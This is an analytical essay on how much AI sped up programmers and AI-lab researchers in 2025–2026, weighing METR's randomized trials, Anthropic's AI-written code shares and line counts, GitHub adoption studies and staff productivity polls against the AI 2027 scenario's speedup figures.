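AI 2027 had AI speeding up research in the spring of 2025. METR measured AI's effect on skilled programmers that same spring and found that it slowed them down. The two results need converting to a common measure before they can be compared, because the scenario's 1.13x is the progress multiplier of a whole lab.

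If coding took half of a researcher's forty-hour week, as it does for Marta, and METR's 0.84x applied to all of it, the same work would take nearly 44 hours, a speedup of 0.91x. By Redwood Research's rule of thumb for turning faster staff into faster progress, the lab's algorithms would improve about 0.95 times as fast as they would without AI. For them to improve 1.13 times as fast through coding alone, coding would have to go about 1.6 times as fast, which is almost exactly what the machine-learning experts predicted for METR's trial and about twice what METR measured.

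There are good reasons to expect a lab to do better than METR's maintainers. Much research code is new and short-lived, like Marta's script for plotting last week's results, and few people outside the team will ever review it. Researchers also often work with methods new to them, which is where the maintainers found AI most useful. But labs also have large, carefully tuned training systems, and the engineers who know those systems best are in much the same position as the maintainers. The trial contains little direct evidence on such work. The closest matches, gpt-neox (a library for training language models) and Hugging Face's transformers library, together supplied 12 of the 246 issues.

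The gap between what people believed and what the trial measured is a more serious problem for the 1.13x figure. That figure was based on five researchers' estimates, and a modest error could erase a gain of that size. METR's machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading labs, overestimated the task speedup by a factor of nearly two. The comparison is imperfect because the five researchers were judging a company's progress, while METR's experts were predicting the result of an experiment. Still, the trial leaves the scenario's starting figure with very little support, though it does not show that the figure was wrong.

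The usual reply to the trial is that it measured one setting at one moment, and METR agrees. In a progress report, METR (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI. Becker and colleagues stress that it does not show that AI fails to help most developers or that later models would slow down the same people. The blog Second Thoughts also read the trial narrowly, as evidence that there was at least one group AI tools were not yet helping.

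The developers worked on most of their issues in February and March 2025, before AI 2027 came out and before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, although its repeat trial was unreliable because developers were reluctant to work without AI.

This reply is convincing for the scenario's 1.5x speedup, which is set in early 2026 and assumes a much more capable AI. A slowdown with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost no evidence about whether a lab could reach that speedup a year later. The reply doesn't work for the 1.13x speedup, because that figure describes the same months as the trial.

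Whether AI had a small effect or none in early 2025 makes little difference to that year's research, since a 1.13x speedup gives a lab only about a month and a half of extra algorithmic progress in a year. It matters more for the forecast, because the formula Lifland intended for the timelines model calculates later speedups from the first one. With Lifland's inputs, cutting the starting gain from 10% to 1% lowers the multiplier at the halfway point to the superhuman coder from 1.87x to 1.27x, so more of the acceleration has to come shortly before the superhuman coder arrives.

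## Why the repeat trial could not give a clean number

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how newer AI tools affected developers' speed. By then, more open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which carry out many steps of a programming task on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the findings in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

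The repeat trial used much the same design as the first, randomly assigning whether developers could use AI on each task. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, who worked on 143 projects. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Task speedup | Confidence interval |
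|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| 10 of those 16, in the second trial | 18% shorter | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Both new intervals include 1x, so neither result rules out AI having no effect. Only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and for a third of the pay, so the rise from 0.84x to 1.22x may not reflect progress over time. The new recruits had a smaller estimated gain than the returning developers, which is a little odd. They worked on smaller and newer projects, and the first trial suggested that AI helps least in large, old projects that the developer knows well, so one might expect them to gain more. With intervals this wide, the difference could be chance. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*,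 pooled both groups and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.06x.

### The missing developers and tasks

Anyone who joined the trial had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. More developers than before said they didn't want to, even though they could choose the tasks and METR would pay them. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline. If they were right about how much it helps them, the average speedup measured among those who joined is too low. METR thinks developers declined mainly because they expected more from AI than before, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

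Developers who joined the trial could still withhold tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This created a selection effect, meaning that the submitted tasks differed from the withheld ones.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, each of which takes an hour without AI. The developer withholds 30 tasks that AI would speed up 3x and submits 70 that it speeds up 1.1x. METR sees only the 70, so it reports 1.1x, even if it randomizes them properly. With AI, the 70 submitted tasks would take 63.6 hours and the 30 withheld ones would take 10. The true speedup across all 100 tasks is therefore 100/73.6, or about 1.36x.

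The error grows if the withheld tasks are long. If each takes three hours without AI and everything else stays the same, the whole list takes 160 hours without AI and 93.6 with it. The true speedup is then 1.71x, but METR still reports 1.1x. The real error is hard to estimate because the 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld tasks, and nobody knows what share of the work they withheld.

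The example also assumes that developers can tell where AI will help. In the first trial they greatly overestimated its overall benefit, but they had some sense of which issues it suited. TFD found the same tendency in the new data. Tasks took 12% less time with AI (1.14x) when developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and 5% less (1.05x) otherwise. This fits METR's explanation, but the evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margin of error.

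### Problems with the tasks that entered the trial

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the no-AI tasks they do finish will be unusually quick, and AI will look less useful than it is.

Some developers also reported that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they added, depended on whether they could use AI. The time saved could therefore understate AI's benefit if developers used it to write extra tests, or overstate it if they accepted sloppier code.

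Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers often work on something else while they wait. If a developer runs agents on two tasks side by side for three hours and records three hours for each, the trial counts six hours of work instead of three, and work with AI looks half as fast as it was.

METR's analysis of its own staff's work with Claude Code suggests that running agents in parallel may matter a lot. Of the seven people studied, the one with the largest estimated time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This doesn't prove that running more agents caused the savings, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. But a trial in which people work on one issue at a time could miss part of the benefit.

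Adding the missing tasks would improve the estimate of time saved, but time saved might then be a less accurate measure of value. The developer with the 20-hour issues might never have done some of them without AI. METR calls such tasks "Cadillac tasks", and they are worth less than the time they appear to save.

### Why the estimate is a floor without a ceiling

METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers, because the missing people and missing tasks probably both lower the estimate. But differences in quality could raise it. The sample is also small enough that, even for the submitted tasks, the true speedup could be below 1.04x or 1.22x.

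Knowing that the estimate is too low doesn't show by how much. TFD tried a rough correction by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones in the data with the largest gains. This gave a 20% reduction in time, or a 1.25x speedup. But those gains came from tasks that developers were willing to submit, so the correction can't account for issues that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. TFD presents the figure as exploratory, and it is not an upper limit.

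Marta, the fictional researcher, needed a 4x coding uplift for her lab to reach a progress multiplier of just under 1.5x. If AI speeds up the submitted tasks by 1.22x, then even if it does all the withheld work instantly, the overall speedup reaches 4x only if the withheld work makes up about 70% of the total, measured in hours without AI. METR thinks the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which makes an average of 4x unlikely for this group, but still possible because a minority of tasks can take up most of the hours. METR is also most likely to have missed the heaviest users of AI, who may resemble a lab's staff more closely.

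### Other designs and the trials of 2026

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Someone who won't give up AI for months of ordinary work might do so for a day, and researchers could watch for people abandoning tasks or running several agents at once. However, a day is too short for the large projects on which agents may save the most time, and it gives people little chance to learn a new tool.

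Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, ran a study of this kind with four engineers who program industrial robots. On each of two days, eight weeks apart, the engineers did half of their tasks with Claude Code and half without AI. The agent made them faster only on a task that needed very repetitive code. Their results with it were better on the second day, but Fares and Herbold had changed the agent's setup in between, so practice may not be the whole reason. The company doesn't allow customers' data on cloud models, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, on a local server with a single AI chip. The study is therefore weak evidence of what the best agents of 2026 can do.

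If researchers give everyone the same tasks, nobody can withhold the ones that suit AI. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used fixed tasks in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and social science, making 50 attempts in all. Random assignment determined which attempts could use Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The task speedup was 2.11x, meaning that attempts by hand took that many times as long as attempts where Codex was allowed.

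The true figure is probably higher, because five of the 25 attempts by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of the 25 AI attempts did. In 19 of the AI attempts, the agent did everything after a person had started it. On the other hand, the participants were running their own study and had no verified answers to check the reproductions against. Much of the work was also installing software and getting unfamiliar code to run, which suits an agent much better than the changes METR's maintainers made to projects they knew well. AI researchers do have to run other people's code, so the result is relevant to a lab, but it covers only one kind of research work.

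The choice of tasks can also greatly affect the measured speedup. A task like Peng and colleagues' small web server favours AI, while a researcher who picks only tasks the best model fails at will find a smaller gain. Letting developers choose their own work, as METR did, avoids this problem but lets them withhold tasks.

METR could also randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, since tasks would no longer be randomized one by one. But METR expects more refusals, because some people would have to do all their work without AI. The method also needs many more people, because differences in skill between the two groups add noise that METR's design avoids. Even with thousands of developers, Cui and colleagues got only a rough estimate.

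A much larger trial in August 2026 gave participants fixed tasks for a single day and randomized by person. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, randomized 6,806 employees of an IT services firm based in India and expected about 5,000 to attend. They assigned 849 people to work without AI and split the rest between a weaker and a stronger set of Anthropic's models. The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools without notice, and participants only learned whether they would have AI when they logged in, so nobody could stay away because of their assignment.

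Participants had seven hours for 14 programming tasks, and hidden tests scored their code. The design should show whether AI helps and whether stronger models help more, but a score doesn't convert directly into a speedup. Someone who earns twice as many points in a fixed time has not necessarily worked twice as fast, because the remaining points may be harder to get. Bennett and colleagues also removed tasks that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, so the measured gain is probably smaller than it would be on an ordinary mix of work. The trial's public registration lists no results yet.

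Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI, as METR did in its pilot with two Anthropic models. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends such comparisons between successive models, partly because new tasks are easy to find. It warns that the results may be too high, because labs train their models on the same kinds of valuable, easily checked tasks that researchers would choose. Multiplying the gains from one model to the next would in principle give the total gain over having no AI, but the first comparison must still be against no AI, and the errors compound with each multiplication.

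Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared two kinds of AI help, partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. They asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. A trial that measures only the time to a first working version would miss the drawback of understanding the code less well.

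Researchers can also study people who choose whether to use AI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers and estimated that those who took up Claude Code or a similar GitHub tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. No one had to work without AI, but the engineers who adopted the agents may have differed from those who didn't, and both groups already had an AI assistant in their code editor.

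## What shares of AI-written code and counts of output show

Counting code is easier than running a trial, because no one has to work without AI. Labs' counts of their own code include some of the largest numbers in this debate. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging (adding to its shared codebase). It also reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

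Both figures rose quickly. Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. Lines per engineer had stayed flat for the four years through 2024. Kwa puts them at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, before they reached 8 times.

Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so staff have no obvious reason to pad their code. The 80% figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's system for crediting code to Claude has gaps, and the lines it doesn't credit include some that ordinary software generated automatically.

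Other labs' figures are similar but harder to interpret. *Lines of code got a better publicist* (2026), a sceptical commentary by an industry veteran, puts the AI-written share of new code at 75% for Google and, "apparently", about 80% for OpenAI. Both numbers are second-hand and come without a definition. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economics paper, reports that by October 2024 AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. If the two Google figures measure the same thing, the share roughly tripled in under two years.

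### The 90% forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said it "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, though programmers would still decide what a program should do and how to design it. Fortune's coverage of the forecast, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), immediately lost some of this hedging, with a photo caption that had AI writing all code within a year.

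Seven months later, Amodei told an interviewer that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams". The fullest check is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimates that AI writes about 50% of merged lines across the company and 90% on a minority of teams. Including throwaway scripts would bring the figure closer to 90%, but people don't usually count those when they talk about how much code an engineer has written.

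Redwood Research expected Amodei's forecast to come true for Anthropic 9 to 15 months after he made it. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic reported that AI wrote "more than 80%" of its merged lines of code, and that its leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. So at Anthropic the forecast came true late if that extra code counts, and nearly came true if only merged code does. Across the software industry it had missed by a wide margin, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, a trade-press article from later in 2025.

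### Why a share is not a speedup

Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day before AI, and AI now writes 80% of the engineer's code. The engineer may still write 100 lines by hand while AI adds 400, which makes 500 lines a day, or 5x. Or the engineer may write 20 lines by hand, let AI write 80, and spend the time saved checking them. That makes 100 lines a day, the same as before. The share is 80% in both cases. In general:

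output now / output before = (hand-written lines now / lines before) / (1 − AI's share)

The share of code written by AI determines total output only if the number of hand-written lines is also known. If that number is unchanged, a share of 80% means 5x the output and a share of 90% means 10x, so when the share is high, a small error in it causes a large error in the output estimate.

Anthropic published both a share (at least 80% of merged code written by Claude) and a count (8x as many lines merged per engineer as in 2024), so the formula can be run backwards. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote at least 640 of those, up to 160 came from other sources, which is more than the engineer's entire output in 2024. It seems unlikely that the engineer wrote that many by hand at a company where one employee reported not having written any code for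 about five months. Most of the 160 lines are probably automatic output or uncredited work by Claude. The 80% share adds very little information once the 8x increase is known.

Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share of AI-written code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. One reader was surprised, expecting at least 4x. The reader argued that engineers at a good company remain responsible for the code they merge, so they should catch a large drop in its value. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to counts of output. Whether 8 times the lines means anything like 8 times the work depends on what those lines contain.

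### What inflates a count of lines

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. Kwa checked this with data from METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. Ten developers had finished issues both with and without AI, and their completed changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI. The central estimate, which Kwa calls sketchy, is 1.83 times.

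Employers who counted lines of code would have wrongly concluded that AI sped up these same developers. Issues took 1.19 times as long with AI and produced about 1.83 times as many lines, so lines per hour rose to about 1.5x while the speed of the work fell to 0.84x. The two estimates cover slightly different groups of developers, and some of the extra lines may have been useful tests, but developers can clearly produce more lines per hour while taking longer to finish their work.

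Dividing Anthropic's 8x by 1.83 gives 4.4x. Using the full range for verbosity gives 3.1x to 6.6x. These corrections use figures from early 2025 models, and today's models may be more or less verbose.

Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates output by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by the time output reached 2.5 times its old level, and the newest models don't seem to Kwa much wordier than their immediate predecessors. Verbosity therefore can't account for most of the later rise from 2.5x to 8x. This is a good argument, but Kwa acknowledges one gap in it. If engineers become so fast that they stop reading the code, nobody will trim it.

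Low-value code is harder to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR, which are more of its "Cadillac tasks", include a tool that diagrams all the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa suggests that such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, and gives a rough lower bound. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at writing this code, an hour spent on it produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand. A sensible person would spend that hour only if the result were worth at least an hour of core work, so the code must be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, as much as ordinary code of the same length. This bound doesn't hold if people write the code for fun.

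One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to value such work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in the company's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but as with any Cadillac task, that estimate overstates what the company gained.

The group of people in the average can change too. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months as a contributor. If sales staff start merging small changes, the average falls and the 8x understates the gain for engineers. The average would rise if occasional contributors stopped, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely, so changes in who is counted probably don't inflate the figure.

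Counts of code written are even less reliable than counts of code merged. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of code-editor logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users produced substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. A count of everything typed or generated would include lines that developers later deleted.

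### Counting something larger than a line

Lines of code are only one of many ways to measure output. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or closely related concepts, with a typical study using about five. The measures differed so much that the reviewers judged it infeasible to pool the results into an average effect. They also found that studies reported good results more often when they relied on opinions and loose trends than when they used objective measurements or statistical tests.

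The research group Epoch AI estimated output in hours of work instead of lines of code. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change merged by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because they count any Cadillac tasks in full.

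An engineer who worked eight hours at 8 times the normal speed would produce 64 hours' worth of work in a day. In Epoch AI's data, three quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth. This is some evidence against very large gains, but the contributors may have spent part of the same day on private code, which would weaken it. The judges' estimates were also imprecise. For the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

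The most detailed study of a single company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), counts pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, and named merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The firm put no limit on what staff could spend on AI tools.

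Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The increase took ten months. Among the 246 developers who were active throughout, the average rose 2.3x, so changes in the workforce don't explain the increase.

It is less certain how much of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept growing with use. Their main estimate of the gain in April 2026 is 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of roughly 1.14x to 1.18x, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, because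 they count the firm's rapid rise in early 2026 as a general time trend. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and productive people may use them more.

The developers could have gamed the order to double their output count by splitting work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features roughly doubled. Bug fixes rose 2.6x, which could mean that developers were clearing an old backlog or repairing mistakes in the new AI-written code. He et al. could not tell which, though they found no sign that developers followed their AI-written changes with an unusual number of fixes.

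The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but people were also checking the code less closely. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The firm coped by handing much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% before the order to 68% by the end, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The revert rate reflects changes that break something soon after they go in, and may miss code that is merely hard to maintain.

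The firm's data also provide a test of Redwood Research's guess about shares. By April 2026, the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Over the same period, lines changed per developer rose by about 2.2x, and pull requests by between 1.5x and 2.1x. Anthropic reported an 8x increase with a similar share of AI-written code, so two companies that use AI for nearly all their coding can differ almost fourfold in how much their code output grows.

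He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the firm was so well placed to benefit from AI. A leading AI lab may be even better placed, because its staff get the newest models first and much of its code is new. At the firm, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This is consistent with the slowdown METR found among maintainers of old projects.

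### From lines of code to released software

A pull request is only one step towards something people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured every stage from writing code to releasing it for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's open-source projects. They counted lines, files, commits (small bundles of changes that a developer saves together), pull requests, projects and finally releases, which are numbered versions ready for use.

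The study matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made an unreliable comparison because many might have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The table compares developers' output five to seven months after adoption with what they would otherwise have produced.

| What developers produced | With autocomplete (2022) | With interactive agents (2025) | All tools combined |
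|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 3.3x | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.5x | 2.9x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 1.4x | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.1x | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |

Interactive agents are tools like Claude Code that work while the developer supervises. The last column adds up the gains from autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone, which Demirer and colleagues measured separately on partly different groups of people. These totals give their headline result that AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180% and releases by only 30%.

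The middle column is the one to compare with Anthropic's report. Developers who started using interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines, almost exactly Anthropic's figure, but released 1.2 times as much software.

Verbosity can explain part of the drop at the top of the table, since wordy code inflates the number of lines and perhaps files, but it can't explain why commits doubled while releases barely changed. The average number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller commits.

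People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool seem to raise output. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to a paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. The rise for interactive agents was 109%, so this bias might explain some of it but not most.

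Other features of the data make the factors a poor guide to professional engineers. The study averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a doubling. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 3.2 times as many commits and the most active quarter 1.6 times as many. The estimate for releases is also unreliable, because most developers hadn't released anything in the weeks before adoption and so dropped out of that comparison. That estimate was 1.29x for people who adopted Claude Code and about 1x for those who adopted Codex or GitHub's own interactive agent.

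Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a simple model. Each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to include. The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can stand in for another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low: extra code does little to replace missing review. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and people put the same effort as before into the next, their fitted model gives

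gain at the next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

For autocomplete, A is 3.3 for lines, and the formula predicts a gain of 1.55x in files, close to the measured 1.5x. Even an unlimited supply of lines would raise the gain in files to only 1.59x. After all five steps from lines to releases, the formula predicts a gain of 1.09x, compared with a measured 1.10x.

The model has two numbers fitted to five data points, so the close match isn't strong evidence for it. It predicts far too small an increase for interactive agents: 1.6x for files, against a measured 2.9x, and 1.09x for releases, against a measured 1.2x. This is probably because agents also help to assemble changes, describe them and prepare them for review, and gains at these later stages have fewer stages left in which to shrink.

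The gains shrink again when measured by how much people use the new software. Apple's App Store was adding 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were flat too. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the extra apps are poor or because people have no more time for apps than before.

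Industry-wide software totals have the same problem. Anthropic notes that GitHub had about a billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports faster growth in new public software packages since coding agents arrived, but cautions that such counts don't establish how much more usable software exists or whether agents caused the growth.

### Does the same shrinkage apply to a lab?

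A lab's researchers mostly write code to run experiments, not to release it, so some of the obstacles in Demirer and colleagues' data matter much less here. Marta's plotting script needs no release, and because she never merges it, a count like Anthropic's doesn't include it. A lab also doesn't need the public to download its experiments. Releases are also a crude measure of what developers achieve, because a project that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without changing the count.

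A lab can also shift its effort from writing code to choosing experiments and reading results. The fitted model excludes this shift because it holds human work at each stage fixed. The lab can hand some of the later steps to AI too. Anthropic has an AI reviewer check every proposed change, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. It also reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified well.

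The same shrinkage occurs, with or without releases, wherever each step needs something that the previous step can't supply. Research needs at least two such things, judgement and chips. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as staff produce more code, and that employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Coding faster also didn't get Marta any more chips.

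A lab's gains should therefore shrink between writing code and improving models, but there is no good reason to expect them to shrink from 8x to 1.2x, as they did for developers on GitHub. They probably shrink less before an experiment starts, because so much research code can skip review and release. Once the experiment starts, the limit is computing power, which matters little in ordinary software development. Kwa starts from the 8x figure, allows for low-value code, and estimates that the resulting researcher uplift is probably more than 2x.

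The counts are suggestive evidence for the scenario's 1.5x multiplier in early 2026. Marta had to produce about four times as much useful code for her lab to get just under that multiplier. Anthropic's engineers merged 5.8 times as many lines in the first quarter of 2026 as in 2024, or about 3.2 times as many after Kwa's central correction for verbosity. By the second quarter, the corrected figure was 4.4. Both corrected figures would be lower if they excluded code that nobody would have missed, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

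## What engineers and researchers say AI does for them

Anthropic has polled its own staff about how much AI helps them, and METR has surveyed technical workers more widely. Anthropic's staff put the gain from AI at about 1.25x in September 2025 and about 4x in April 2026. The same people did not answer the same question both times, so the two figures don't reliably show how much the gain changed over those seven months.

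### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

In the most detailed of these surveys, Anthropic (2025) questioned 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive (1.5x). They estimated that the gain a year earlier had been 20% (1.2x).

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered staff ranges such as 40% to 60% "more done in the same time". The top range, which 14% of the staff chose, was anything over 100%. It covered both someone who felt 2.1 times as productive and someone who felt ten times as productive, so the survey could hardly have produced an average of 4x, whatever people believed.

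About half of the respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels, and the rest were among 207 people the survey team messaged directly. The form asked for their names. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply, and that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their own company's product.

Anthropic's other polls appear in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model on how it tested the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a few technical staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and then estimated how much more productive it made them. As a safety check, Anthropic treated a median estimate below 3x as one sign that the model was not yet close to automating the company's research.

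| Poll | Who answered | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Average 1.5x |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 researchers, 6 of whom gave a number | Median 1.25x, average 1.4x |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Median 2x, average 3.2x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2x, average 2.5x |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 staff | Geometric mean about 4x |

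The six estimates in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* were gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The 1.25x figure comes from their median, 25%.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code most. The 18 respondents gave a median answer of 2x and an average of 3.2x, so the model passed the 3x check only because the check used the median. A few very large answers raised the average. Nine respondents reported at least 2x, and for the overall average to reach 3.2x, those nine must have averaged more than 4.4x.

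A reader commenting on Redwood Research's essay about the 4x figure quoted the results for Opus 4.6, which ranged from 1.3x to 8x. Without the 8x answer, the average drops from 2.5x to about 2.2x. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, but its median was the same and its average was lower. Each poll had fewer than 20 people, so this probably reflects who took part more than it reflects the models.

### Why 1.25x and 4x don't make a trend

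Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a poll that asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean gives a few very high answers less weight than an ordinary average does. METR describes the survey as a 130-person poll on Slack, the workplace chat service.

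*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) treats the 1.25x and the 4x as the start and end of a seven-month rise in coding uplift. But the 1.25x is the median of six researchers' answers, while the 4x is the geometric mean from a poll about twenty times as large. The difference in who answered matters more than the difference in statistics. The geometric mean of the six answers, which were about Sonnet 4.5, is 1.35x, close to their median, whereas the 132 staff who answered a month earlier, about older models, averaged 1.5x. The gain over working without AI grows twelvefold by April if the series starts at 1.25x (from 0.25 to 3), but sixfold if it starts at 1.5x (from 0.5 to 3).

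The staff were also estimating their productivity in general, which for someone like Marta rises much less than coding uplift.

Redwood Research objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x meant. It might mean that without AI, staff would need four weeks to repeat last week's work, or the company would need four times as many people, or everyone would have to work four times as fast at everything. Redwood Research thought a true value of 4x was very unlikely for the last of these, which is researcher uplift. Its own guess, which it called imprecise, was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would give answers closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Redwood Research welcomed the additional information about the poll that Anthropic later released in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

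In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic looked into each claim and found a real contribution, but a smaller or different one than staff had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

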